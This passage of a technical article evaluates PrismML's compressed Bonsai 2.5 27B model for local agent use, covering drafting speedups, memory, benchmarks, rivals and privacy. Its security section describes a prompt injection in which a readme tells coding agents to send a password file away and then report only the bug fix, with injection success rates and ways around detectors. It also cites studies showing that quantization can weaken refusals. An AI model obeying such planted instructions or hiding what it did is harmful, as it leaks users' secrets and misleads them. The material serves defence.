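3. The software compares the two. The full model also puts `.` after `math`, so that draft stays. After `math.` it prefers `ceil`, so the software replaces `floor` and discards the bracket, which followed a wrong token.

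This pass produced two tokens. If three drafts had been correct, it would have produced four, because the full model also supplies the token after the last draft. The pass would still have produced one token if the first draft had been wrong, the same number as without MTP.

Checking three drafts takes little longer than generating one token because the processor reads each weight once and uses it at every position. Without drafts, it performs one multiplication and one addition for each weight it reads, leaving most of its arithmetic capacity unused.

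Software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it needs a rule for accepting a draft. If the small layer gives a token probability q and the full model gives it p, the software keeps the draft with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. For example, if the small layer gives `floor` 60% and `ceil` 40%, and the full model gives them 30% and 70%, the software keeps every `ceil` draft and half of the `floor` drafts. It changes the other half to `ceil`, so `floor` ends up at 30% and `ceil` at 40% + 30% = 70%. These are exactly the full model's probabilities, so MTP changes the speed of generation without changing the quality of the text.

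How much it helps depends on how often the drafts are right. If each draft has a chance a of matching and the layer drafts k tokens, a pass produces on average:

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ tokens

With a = 0.7 and k = 3, each round produces 2.53 tokens on average. If drafting and checking make a round take 1.5 times as long as an ordinary pass, the model runs 1.7 times as fast. Cornelißen repeats PrismML's figure of a 1.5 to 1.8 times speedup on NVIDIA cards. If that figure is right, the RTX 4090 would generate 113 to 136 tokens per second without MTP, or 67% to 80% of its limit, which is believable.

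### When MTP helps less

In the same example, if only 40% of the drafts matched, a pass would produce 1.62 tokens and the gain would shrink to 8%. The gain can change within a single task because code that repeats lines from an open file is easier to predict than unusual reasoning.

Longer drafts soon stop adding speed. At a = 0.7, a fifth drafted token is accepted only 17% of the time, but the layer has to draft it every time. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum tried drafts of four, five and six tokens with a 4-bit Qwen3.6 27B, and five seemed to work best (*MTP+llama.cpp*). The gain from drafting also shrinks when one computer serves several people at once, because the processor already uses each weight for several tokens and has less spare computing capacity.

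Apple's processors may benefit least from MTP. In July, PrismML supplied a separate helper model for drafting, which produced about 3.7 tokens per round on an H100. Generation was only 1.34 times as fast, so each round must have taken about 2.8 times as long as a normal pass. On Apple hardware, checking the drafts took too long to be worthwhile, and PrismML left the helper off by default. MTP uses a much smaller drafting layer, but the full model still has to check its drafts.

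### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Before generating a response, the model has to process the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the processor can handle hundreds per pass, and arithmetic rather than memory limits the speed. Compression therefore speeds up prompt processing much less than generation. On Bartlett's RTX 3090, the September model processed prompts only 4% faster than the 4-bit version. MTP doesn't speed up prompt processing at all.

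PrismML reports that the H100 processes a 2,000-token prompt at 3,200 tokens per second and the RTX 4090 at about 3,060, so either card takes about two thirds of a second. The H100 can do several times as much arithmetic as the RTX 4090, so its 5% lead suggests that the software leaves most of the H100's capacity unused. With MTP, the H100 generates 291 tokens per second, 43% more than the RTX 4090.

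Most speeds for version 2.5 on smaller hardware come from users. *Ternary Bonsai 2.5* (Langner, 2026) collects several from a Reddit thread and two from PrismML's model card. The table also includes measurements of the two earlier models. A dash means the source doesn't give that detail.

| Hardware | Model | File and software | Generation, tokens/s | Prompt, tokens/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
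| H100 | 2.5 | MTP | 291 | 3,200 | PrismML |
| RTX 4090 | 2.5 | MTP | 204 | 3,060 | PrismML |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2.5 | – | about 200 | – | User, in Langner |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 2.5 | – | 57 | – | User, in Langner |
| Mac with M4 Pro | 2.5 | – | 29 | – | Model card, in Langner |
| Intel Core Ultra, built-in graphics | 2.5 | – | 23 | – | Model card, in Langner |
| Mac mini with M5 Pro, 24 GB | 2.5 | Q2_0 | 22 | – | User, in Cornelißen |
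| Mac mini, 24 GB, chip not named | 2.5 | – | 7–8 | – | User, in Cornelißen |
| RTX 5090 | September | – | up to 143 | – | PrismML |
| M5 Max | September | – | 46.8 | – | PrismML |
| RTX 3090 | September | PQ2_0, modified llama.cpp | 77.6 | 1,476 | Bartlett |
| M5 Max | July | 7.2 GB file, modified llama.cpp | 44.0 | 830 | PrismML |
| M5 Pro | July | 7.2 GB file, modified llama.cpp | 26.2 | 393 | PrismML |
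| M4 Pro | July | 7.2 GB file, modified llama.cpp | 18.0 | 125 | PrismML |

The bandwidth limit helps show which speeds relied on MTP. An RTX 5070 Ti has 896 GB/s of bandwidth and could not exceed 151 tokens per second without drafting, so the user who reported 200 was almost certainly using MTP. The RTX 5060 Ti has half the bandwidth and a limit of 76, so its 57 tokens per second appears to be generation without drafting. Twice the bandwidth and a 1.75x speedup from MTP would account for the whole difference between the two cards.

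On the M4 Pro, speed rose from 18 tokens per second in July to 29 with version 2.5. The smaller file accounts for at most a 21% rise, to about 22 tokens per second. The rest must come from faster software, MTP, or both.

Langner notes that 50 tokens per second is faster than anyone reads, but that the model writes long reasoning before it answers. At 57 tokens per second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take almost a minute and a half.

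An agent also has to read a lot of text. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens of files and error messages, and the model writes 800 tokens in reply. On the RTX 4090, the model takes 1.6 seconds to read the input and 3.9 to write the reply, so 40 steps take under four minutes. At the July model's speeds on an M5 Pro, reading takes 13 seconds and writing takes 31, so 40 steps take 29 minutes. These times assume that the software caches its results for earlier text. If a harness changes something near the beginning, such as by deleting old reasoning, the model has to process everything after that point again.

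### What a long context costs

In each full-attention layer, the KV cache holds two lists of numbers per token. The "key" serves to find relevant earlier tokens, and the "value" is the information the layer takes from them. Qwen gives each list four heads of 256 numbers. With 16 full-attention layers and two bytes per number, one token takes up:

16 layers × 2 lists × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes

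A 32K context (32,768 tokens) therefore needs 2.15 GB, and a 128K context (131,072 tokens) needs 8.59 GB, which is more than the weights take up. If all 64 layers used full attention, the 128K context would need 34 GB. Each of the other 48 layers stores its fixed-size summary as 48 tables of 128 × 128 numbers. Across those 48 layers, that is about 38 million numbers, or 0.15 GB at four bytes each.

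PrismML's July measurements support this arithmetic because the model it measured has the same layer layout. Peak memory rose from 8.7 GB at 10,000 tokens to 14.7 GB at 100,000, an increase of about 67,000 bytes per token. Subtracting the weights and cache from those peaks leaves about 1 GB for the summaries, temporary results and other working memory, although PrismML puts this overhead at about 1.3 GB.

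The image encoder of version 2.5 has 0.47 billion weights, according to Local Model Watch, which makes 0.94 GB at 16 bits. With the smallest file, a session needs:

| Part | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (PTQ1_0) | 5.99 GB | 5.99 GB |
| KV cache at 16 bits | 2.15 GB | 8.59 GB |
| Working memory | 1.00 GB | 1.00 GB |
| Total for text | 9.14 GB | 15.58 GB |
| Image encoder | 0.94 GB | 0.94 GB |
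| Total with images | 10.08 GB | 16.52 GB |

The Q2_0 file adds 1.68 GB to every total. The MTP version of each file also needs somewhat more memory. Judging by the base model's dimensions, the drafting layer has about 0.4 billion weights, which would take up 0.1 GB in ternary form or 0.8 GB at 16 bits.

Storing the cache at about four bits per number shrinks it to roughly a quarter of its size, so 128K tokens take up no more memory than 32K did before. PrismML called this "near-lossless" in July. An agent relies on the cache for the exact names of files and functions from much earlier in a task, so the setting is worth testing on a long task before regular use.

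A long context also slows generation, because the processor reads the cache along with the weights for each new token. With 8,192 tokens in the context, Bartlett's RTX 3090 took 0.56 ms longer per token, close to the 0.57 ms that reading 0.54 GB of cache should take. At 128K tokens, the RTX 4090's limit without MTP falls from 170 tokens per second to 69, or to about 125 with a 4-bit cache. Agents spend much of their time at these lengths, so a speed measured on a short prompt overstates how fast they will run.

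### What fits on 6, 8, 12 and 16 GB

A graphics card sold as 6 GB holds about 6.4 GB, because manufacturers count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes. The smallest file and the working memory need 7 GB before the first token of conversation, and the desktop usually takes some of the card's memory as well.

The model can still run with part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, but Langner warns that this slows it down considerably. If a card with 300 GB/s of bandwidth holds 4.5 GB of the weights and ordinary memory with 60 GB/s holds the other 1.43 GB, reading the first part takes 15 ms and the second 24 ms. The limit drops from 51 tokens per second to 26, even though three quarters of the weights are still on the card.

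The table below gives the longest context, in tokens, that fits on larger cards. It allows 1 GB for working memory and 0.5 GB for the desktop, but nothing for images or MTP. The model's own limit is 262K tokens.

| Card | PTQ1_0, 16-bit cache | PTQ1_0, 4-bit cache | Q2_0, 16-bit cache | Q2_0, 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 GB | 17,000 | 67,000 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
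| 12 GB | 82,000 | 262,000 | 57,000 | 227,000 |
| 16 GB | 148,000 | 262,000 | 122,000 | 262,000 |

The 8 GB minimum listed by Local Model Watch is right only for the smallest file. In Bartlett's test, the September model's middle-sized file peaked at 8,118 MiB with an 8K context. An 8 GB card has 8,192 MiB, which would leave only 74 MiB for the desktop. Langner's recommendation of 12 GB is safer, and the table shows it is enough for serious agent work if the cache is compressed.

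Macs share one pool of memory between the graphics processor and everything else. A 16 GB Mac can run Q2_0 with a 32K context in about 11 GB, which leaves about 5 GB for the operating system, a browser and the programs that the agent starts. The user with the 24 GB Mac mini fitted a 128,000-token context alongside the Q2_0 file. Together they should take about 17 GB with an uncompressed cache.

PrismML also lists iPhones, without saying which ones. In July, it ruled out its ternary 27B model for phones because iOS allows an app only about 6 GB, and recommended the 1-bit model instead. Version 2.5's weights alone would take up nearly all of that memory even in the tightest packing, and Apple's MLX format is larger. The iPhone claim is hard to reconcile with PrismML's earlier figures unless the company has a smaller format for phones or newer iPhones allow more memory per app.

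### Which software runs which file

The September model ran only in PrismML's fork of llama.cpp, a modified copy that PrismML maintains. The Q2_0 file of version 2.5 runs in standard llama.cpp, which Cornelißen considers the biggest practical improvement in the release. People can now run the model alongside others in programs built on llama.cpp, without maintaining a second installation.

PTQ1_0 still needed the fork on 26 November, when PrismML's code for it was awaiting review by the llama.cpp project. PQ2_0 probably needs the fork too, since Bartlett found in September that standard llama.cpp could not load it. Q2_0 does not fit on an 8 GB card, so owners of those cards depend on the fork until llama.cpp accepts the new code. The fork is only slightly slower. When Bartlett ran the same 4-bit model in both programs, generation speeds were within 1% of each other, and the fork processed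 prompts a little over 2% more slowly.

On a Mac, llama.cpp is an alternative to MLX and uses the graphics processor through Apple's Metal system. PrismML also supplied its own forks of MLX for the July model. PrismML does not list AMD cards as supported hardware, but the hipfire project ran the July model on them.

### Energy

PrismML's energy figure, measured for the September model on an RTX 4090, is 0.714 milliwatt-hours per token, or about 0.7 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. PrismML calls this 40% more efficient than an 8B model at full precision. Such a model reads 16 GB of weights per token, 2.7 times as much as Bonsai, but does less than a third of the arithmetic, so it makes sense that Bonsai saves proportionally less energy than memory traffic.

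Bartlett's RTX 3090 drew about 400 watts under load with both the September model and the 4-bit version. If it drew that much throughout generation, the September model used 1.4 milliwatt-hours per token and the 4-bit version used 2.7. Nearly all of the saving came from generating tokens faster. Version 2.5 should use less energy per task than the September model if it needs fewer tokens, but the November announcement gives no energy measurement. The old per-token figure is a poor guide because, with MTP, each pass produces more tokens but the processor also computes draft tokens that it discards.

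## What outside tests and rival models show

All the scores in the November release table come from PrismML. On 26 November, two days after the release, Cornelißen wrote that nobody had yet measured them independently. The first outside evidence came from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where the announcement drew over 500 points and about 170 comments. The comments included many more reports of practical use than the thread about the September model.

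### Eight long agent tasks

The most useful report compares the two Bonsai versions on eight long agent tasks that one user put together. Both version 2.5 and the September model solved five, but version 2.5 needed 17% fewer steps and 29% less time.

Total time fell more than the number of steps, so the average step was about 14% quicker (0.71 / 0.83 ≈ 0.86). If the user kept the same software and settings, version 2.5 probably also wrote less in each step. This fits PrismML's statement that the new model needs fewer turns and tokens. Faster software could also have shortened the steps, but it wouldn't have reduced their number.

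The tie doesn't rule out an improvement as large as the jump from 60.8 to 75.6 on SWE-bench Verified, because eight tasks are far too few. At those two success rates, the models would solve an average of 4.9 and 6.0 tasks out of eight. If their results were independent, the better model would tie or lose in 35% of such tests. Five successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate from about 25% to 91%.

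The result suggests that the user's tasks were harder than those in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. If version 2.5 had the same 90.5% success rate as on AppWorld, it would solve five or fewer of eight tasks only about 3% of the time.

### A Tetris clone and a loan calculator

Another user had version 2.5 build a Tetris clone autonomously on a Mac mini with 24 GB of memory. The model reportedly ran at 7 to 8 tokens per second, or about 27,000 tokens an hour, which is slow for this kind of work. Tetris is an easy test because public code contains many clones of it.

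A user running the model on a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip and 32 GB of memory asked it for a simple loan calculator. The model hit the output limit, and the result was unusable. A loan calculator needs little more than one formula and a few input fields, so the task was probably not too hard for the model. It may have kept thinking until it ran out of tokens, which is the fault PrismML tried to fix in this release, or the user may have set a low limit.

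Users had reported worse results in September. According to KIberblick's account of that discussion, a browser demo of the September model immediately went into a loop and made visible reasoning errors. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison waited 18 minutes and 20 seconds after asking the model for a drawing written as code. On another user's M1 Pro Mac, the same request took a little over 38 minutes at 14.2 tokens per second, or roughly 32,000 tokens.

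Compression may not be the only cause, because the base model also thinks for a long time. In a blog post about Qwen3.8 27B, Willison describes waiting several minutes at the default reasoning level for an animated circle unrelated to the request. Willison recommends starting with low reasoning or none. PrismML ran its November benchmarks at the "xhigh" level, so they are a poor guide for people who follow this advice with Bonsai.

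### A routing test of the September model

Bartlett, who measured the September model's speed on an RTX 3090, also tested how well it sorts incoming messages for Bartlett's own agent. Before the agent acts on a message, the model fills in three fields, each with four possible labels. "Tool" determines whether the agent searches the web, looks in its document store or simply answers, and "mode" is a second routing choice. "Scope" depends on whether the message refers to something said earlier, as "make it shorter" does.

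An item counts as correct only if all three fields are right. Bartlett ran 47 items through the September model and a 4-bit version of the base model, with thinking turned off and the same instructions for both. Bartlett tested each model twice, and each gave the same answers both times.

| | 4-bit Qwen3.8 27B | September model |
|---|---|---|
| All three fields correct | 19 | 12 |
| Tool correct | 28 | 28 |
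| Mode correct | 24 | 27 |
| Scope correct | 28 | 18 |
| Valid format | 47 | 47 |

The scope field accounts for the entire loss. On tool and mode alone, the September model would have won 26 items to 23. Its answers were always in the right format, so a harness could not detect when it had interpreted a message wrongly.

With 47 items, and if the models' results are independent, the ten-item gap on scope is about two standard errors and the overall gap of seven is about one and a half. The pattern of mistakes is stronger evidence than their number. In 23 of its 29 wrong scope answers, the September model answered "facts" when the right label was "session" or "all". Random mistakes would have been spread more evenly over the wrong labels.

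The test is hard, since even the 4-bit version got fewer than half the items right, and scope has been the hardest field for every model Bartlett has tried. Turning off thinking may also have hurt the September model more than the 4-bit version. PrismML's benchmarks allow a model to reason first, which may help it detect that a message refers back to an earlier one.

These results apply only to the September model. PrismML trained version 2.5 to keep track of a task's objective through a long interaction, which may or may not have improved how well it understands references to earlier messages. Bartlett could test this in about 25 seconds if version 2.5 matches the September model's speed of 0.53 seconds per item.

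### What an equal-memory comparison requires

PrismML claims that version 2.5 is by far the strongest agentic model of its memory footprint. Testing this would require giving rival models the same total memory, not just choosing ones with files of the same size. Some models need a much larger KV cache per token than others, so a rival with a 5 GB file could need more memory than Bonsai by the end of a long task.

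The harness has to stay the same too, and testing with two or three would be better than with one, since each may suit some models more than others.

The token budget matters because a model that generates more reasoning tokens can score higher but take much longer. Suppose one model solves 60% of tasks using 60,000 tokens each, and another solves 50% using 20,000. The second can make three attempts with the tokens the first uses for one. If the attempts were independent and an automatic test could pick out a success, the second model would solve 87.5% of tasks. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the second model could still solve more tasks than the first.

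Such a comparison also needs enough tasks. For two models that each solve around 70% of them, and again assuming independent results, it takes about 170 tasks for a gap of ten percentage points to equal two standard errors. With eight tasks, the standard error of the gap is 23 points.

### Rivals at about 6 GB

The table below lists the sizes of the obvious alternatives. The calculated sizes use 1.76 bits per weight for PrismML's format and 5.2 for a typical 4-bit build.

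| Model | Size of the weights | Origin of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 2 9B | 2.0 GB | Calculated |
| Ordinary 9B model, 4-bit | 5.9 GB | Calculated |
| Bonsai 2.5 27B | 5.9 GB | PrismML |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 2-bit | 9.4 GB | KIberblick |
| Qwen3.8 27B, 4-bit | 17.6 GB | KIberblick |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 GB | Botmonster Tech |
| Flint (40B), 4-bit | 26 GB | Calculated |

The closest match to Bonsai 2.5 27B in memory use is a 4-bit version of a model with about 9 billion weights. For example, a conventional 4-bit build of the Qwen3.5 model that PrismML used as the starting point for Bonsai 2 9B would take up almost exactly as much memory.

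Version 2.5 would probably win that comparison. It starts from a newer model three times as large and keeps most of that model's ability. To match it on SWE-bench Verified, the 9B model would have to fix 378 of the 500 bugs. But a conventional 4-bit conversion usually does little damage, so the 9B model would keep nearly all of its ability. The claim that version 2.5 is "by far the strongest" still needs to be tested.

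The 9B model could also process prompts up to three times as fast as Bonsai, because it would need only a third of the arithmetic. It could generate text at about the same speed, because it would read the same number of bytes per token.

Bonsai 2 9B takes up only about 2 GB and would fit on many devices that can't hold the 27B model. PrismML left it out of its November table, so buyers with enough memory for either model can't see what the extra 4 GB gets them in agentic work.

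Conventional 2-bit builds of the base model are the weakest competitors. According to PrismML's September model card, whose figures KIberblick repeats, a 9.4 GB 2-bit version kept 84.1% of the base model's average over 20 benchmarks. The September Bonsai kept 98.2% in a file almost 40% smaller. Its average score was about 12 points higher, a gap much too large to come from rounding or a few lucky answers.

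The same average didn't reveal the September model's failures on long tasks, so it can't settle which build makes the better agent. PrismML's November model card offers some evidence. In the tables that Local Model Watch reproduced, version 2.5 scored 27.0 on DeepSWE, while two other compressed versions of the base model scored 22.6 and 17.7. With 113 tasks, Bonsai's leads are roughly one and two standard errors, so neither is conclusive on its own.

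PrismML's figures are good evidence that version 2.5 is the best way to run Qwen3.8 27B in 6 GB, but they don't include the many smaller models that would fit in the same memory.

### What more memory buys

A user with a 24 GB graphics card can run the base model in a conventional 4-bit build. In September, this build kept 98.7% of the base model's average, only half a percentage point more than the ternary model. Bartlett still considered the 4-bit build safer for anyone with enough memory, arguing that the September Bonsai's speed was not worth losing "a field of judgement".

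Version 2.5 narrows the gap with the full-precision base model on Terminal-Bench, but still trails it by 10.7 points. The 4-bit version of the base model would keep most of that lead if it lost only 1% or 2% on this test, as it did on the general average. That isn't a safe assumption, because the September model's general average looked just as good.

With the same allowances as for the smaller cards and an uncompressed cache, a 24 GB card has room for the full 262,000 tokens of context alongside the smallest Bonsai file, but only about 100,000 alongside the larger 4-bit build. An owner of such a card therefore has to choose between more accurate weights and a longer context, unless compressing the cache proves harmless for the task.

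Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, is a newer rival at about 20 GB. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) explains that it has 26.4 billion weights but uses only 3.4 billion for each token. Each layer contains 128 small networks called experts and sends each token to eight of them. This saves time but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

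Thinking Machines also shrank its model partway through training, then trained it further to restore its performance. Inkling 2 Mini started with 384 experts per layer, and the company removed two thirds of them. It then trained the model to imitate a larger Inkling model on a trillion tokens and used reinforcement learning on another 2.2 trillion. Most of the weights were at 4-bit precision during training, so the published model has no separate conversion loss.

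Thinking Machines and PrismML each list scores for Qwen3.8 27B alongside their own model's, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Test | Bonsai 2.5 | Qwen, PrismML's table | Difference | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen, Thinking Machines' table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6 | 80.6 | −5.0 | 79.2 | 77.8 | +1.4 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 27.0 | 30.1 | −3.1 | 48.2 | 42.2 | +6.0 |
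| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60.1 | 70.8 | −10.7 | 71.6 | 73.0 | −1.4 |

Measured against the base model, Inkling leads Bonsai by about 9 points on DeepSWE, about 9 on Terminal-Bench and about 6 on SWE-bench Verified. The raw gap on DeepSWE is 21 points, but the two companies' scores for the base model differ by 12. The adjusted leads are a plausible gain from using three times the memory, though they rest on both companies' own figures.

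Bonsai's benchmark results could be a poor guide to how it performs on a real repository, as Inkling's were. Botmonster Tech reports that the first independent test on real coding work placed Inkling below Qwen, because Inkling read the code but never edited a file. Inkling also did worse than Qwen on long conversations and on instructions with many constraints, both of which are normal for a coding agent.

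Recursive's Flint is larger still. Smith (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint Puts a Fast Agentic Coding Model on Developers’ Laptops* that it is an open-weight coding model with 40 billion parameters, designed to run on developers' own machines. Recursive promises fast responses, privacy for source code and no charge per token, much as PrismML does.

At exactly four bits per weight, Flint would take up 20 GB. At the 5.2 bits of a typical 4-bit build, it would need 26 GB before any context, which is more than a 24 GB card holds. A laptop that can run Flint therefore costs much more than one that can run Bonsai. The extra parameters also don't guarantee a better agent. Inkling and the base model are almost the same size, yet they differ by 13 points on Vibe Code Bench, one of the coding tests in Thinking Machines' table.

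Langner concludes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models independently, that no amount of memory in an ordinary laptop lets a user match the large cloud models. Langner puts Bonsai a tier below ChatGPT and its competitors. The firm tested the uncompressed Qwen3.8 27B, Bonsai's base model, so its result doesn't measure the damage from compression. But it gives a rough ceiling for Bonsai, whose overall scores are slightly below the base model's.

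### The critics' case

In September, a commenter on Hacker News accused PrismML of choosing flattering benchmarks. The 20 tests behind the 98.2% figure did not include long agent runs. KIberblick points out that they did include AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long texts. But AA-LCR does not test whether a model can act on dozens of results in a row. The September model, which PrismML announced under the heading "Near-Lossless Compression", solved nothing on DeepSWE in the scores PrismML published later, which supports the commenter's criticism.

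PrismML answered this criticism well with its November release, which, as Cornelißen notes, targeted the weakness users had complained about. Five of the seven tests in the new table require the model to act as an agent, and PrismML printed the September model's score of zero next to the new score. It published the zero only once it had a better model to show, but that score is still more useful to buyers than another high average would have been.

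Several commenters complained in November that benchmark results mean little unless the quantization, file format and software are reported. For Bonsai, the file format should matter least, since all three llama.cpp files contain the same weights. The software and the precision of the cache could affect the results. PrismML names the harness for DeepSWE in its table and refers readers to its technical paper for the rest. Cornelißen's account of the user reports doesn't give a file format for the eight-task test or for the Tetris and loan calculator attempts.

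One commenter said that this family of models repeatedly disappoints. Complaints go back to July, when a user reported on the first 27B model's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, that the ternary version had become much worse at Russian and kept slipping into English. This fits hipfire's measurements, in which the July model was also weak on ordinary prose. PrismML's training may have neglected Russian and ordinary prose.

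The seven tests in the November announcement cover coding and tool use, so higher scores on them are no evidence that the model's performance has recovered in Russian or in summarizing documents, one of the uses PrismML recommends. For coding, Cornelißen suggests trying the model on multi-step tasks in your own repository, because the September model was weak at such tasks.

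## Privacy, security and safeguards when the agent runs locally

PrismML says in its November announcement that local deployment lets products "process sensitive material on the user's device". This is true of the model itself, which needs no network connection once the weights are on the disk, as anyone can confirm by turning off the Wi-Fi. But the agent's other parts may send data elsewhere.

### What stays on the device and what leaves it

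As k33g explains in *One day, one feature* (2026), the harness carries out every tool call, so the harness and its tools determine where the data goes.

In an example from the documentation for PrismML's July model, a program sends the question "What is the weather in Lisbon?" and a description of a weather tool to a server on the same computer. The model replies with a call to that tool, and so far nothing has left the machine. A real weather tool would then send the word "Lisbon" to an online service. That hardly matters for a city, but a search query that an agent writes while reading a confidential contract could contain the client's name.

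| What the agent does | What leaves the device |
|---|---|
| Reads a local file or runs a local test | Nothing, unless the test itself contacts a server |
| Searches the web | The search terms and the addresses of the pages it opens |
| Installs a software package | The package's name and version |
| Uses a remote tool, such as an online calendar | Everything in the tool call |
| Passes a hard step to a cloud model | Usually the whole context so far |

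The last row is the most serious. Suppose an agent adds 5,800 tokens to its context at each step, as in the speed example for the RTX 4090. If it passes step 21 to a cloud model, it uploads about 116,000 tokens, including the contents of files it opened only to rule out. A harness designed to limit uploads could send a single function instead.

The same agent program can be private or not, depending on one setting, the source of its model. *Prospero* (2026), a blog post introducing a coding harness of that name, lists three possible sources: llama.cpp, a model on an employer's own servers, and the paid services of OpenAI and Anthropic. Trying out Bonsai can also involve an upload. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B*, an online demo of the July model, runs on the servers of the cloud company Together, so a person who pastes in a confidential report to test the model's summaries sends the report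 to those servers.

Cornelißen recommends version 2.5 to people who need a coding agent for code that must not leave the device. It suits them as long as they also block the harness's network access or restrict it to a few known addresses.

### Instructions hidden in files and web pages

The agent's context mixes the user's request with the contents of every file and web page it has opened. Markers show where a tool's output begins and ends, but the model treats that output as information rather than instructions only because it was trained to, and it doesn't always do so. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means writing an instruction into a document in the hope that the agent will obey it.

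In the web-shop example, the attacker might add a line to the readme file of a software library that the shop uses. The line tells coding agents to send the file containing the shop's passwords to a certain address before they run any tests. If the model obeys, it writes an ordinary tool call and the harness runs it. The passwords then leave the machine, even though the model runs locally. The agent may then fix the page count and report only that. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public attack competition whose organisers checked for this kind of concealment as well as for the harmful action.

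Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that are dangerous when an agent combines them: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Running a model locally doesn't by itself remove any of the three. An offline agent lacks the third, so it can't leak private data, but an instruction hidden in text it reads could still make it delete files.

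Small open-weight models obey such instructions most of the time. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) gives these rates for two Qwen models from an older generation:

| Defence | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 86% |
| A warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Spotlighting | 47% | 42% |
| Spotlighting plus a detector | – | 0% |

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and a detector scans that text for attacks. With no defence, the larger model followed an attacker's instructions more often, perhaps because it is better at following instructions in general.

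An attacker can plant text in several places, so the overall chance of success can be higher than the 42% rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 80% of the time. The 0% result may also understate the risk. The margins of error for the other defences suggest about 150 attempts each, and zero successes in 150 is compatible with a true rate of around 2%. An attacker who knows which detector the harness uses can also write text to get past it.

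*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) compares open and closed models on documents with hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B, 85.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and 83.8% on Mistral 7B, compared with 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. The three open models are much smaller than Qwen3.8 27B and at least two years old, so their rates are a poor estimate for Bonsai. Size and age could also explain the gap between open and closed models. But size alone doesn't prevent attacks, since the benchmark built from the competition includes 276 successful ones on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model with almost nine times as many weights as Bonsai.

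None of these experiments included a ternary model. PrismML trained version 2.5 to make better use of tool output, which could make it harder to divert if it keeps to the original goal, or easier if it responds more readily to what it reads.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Since no model resists every attack, the safest defences are outside the model. For the page-count bug, the agent needs to read and edit one repository and run pytest. It doesn't need the user's email, the shop's passwords or the internet. The user can run the agent in a container or virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the computer, with a copy of the repository and a connection only to the local model server. If the agent then obeys a hidden instruction, it can damage only the copy. The user reviews the changes before merging them.

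A list of permitted tools helps less by itself. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Qwen2.5 7B still followed 88% of the injected instructions when such a list was the only defence. The harness won't run a forbidden tool, so the list stops attacks that need one, but many attacks need only a permitted tool, such as the command line.

The paper also covers human approval and taint tracking. With taint tracking, the harness records which parts of the context came from untrusted sources and applies stricter rules to actions that depend on them. For example, it could let an agent send messages freely until the agent opens a web page, then require confirmation.

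Confirmation works best for the few actions that the user can't undo, such as sending an email, making a payment, deleting files without a backup or publishing code. If a harness asks for approval at all 40 steps of a task, most people will soon approve everything without reading it. Some setups skip even the first warning. For example, the download page for PrismML's July model has a command that connects the model to OpenClaw, an agent program. It includes the options `--non-interactive` and `--accept-risk`, so anyone who runs it accepts the risk without being asked.

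Harnesses vary widely in how much access they give an agent. *Prospero* can control the desktop with clicks and keystrokes and copy itself to other computers that the user can log in to. These features are useful for testing software, but they would give a successful attacker access to far more than one repository.

### Does compression weaken refusals?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as how to make a weapon. Compression rounds the same weights that this training changes. Refusals may be especially sensitive to this rounding because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that starts with "Sure" instead of "I can't" will often go on to comply.

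The clearest warning comes from Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, who tested 45 compressed versions of six models with up to 7 billion weights. In ten of them, the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while a standard measure of answer quality barely fell or even rose. Five of the ten were:

| Model | Conversion | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
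|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K, "2-bit" | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K, "2-bit" | −2.1 | −11.4 |

A developer who checked only the quality score would have approved all five. The largest losses were at four bits, so the number of bits doesn't explain the damage. Kadadekar found that llama.cpp's usual 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points.

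Quantization can also make refusals more common. Kaya (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at four. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B instead became more likely to produce harmful content when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, doing so in 24.2% of cases at four bits, up from 18.0% at 16. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

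Kadadekar and Kaya found opposite effects in 4-bit versions of the same Llama model, but they used different conversion methods and prompts. Kaya argues that the effect depends on the particular rounding errors, so each compressed version has to be compared with its original.

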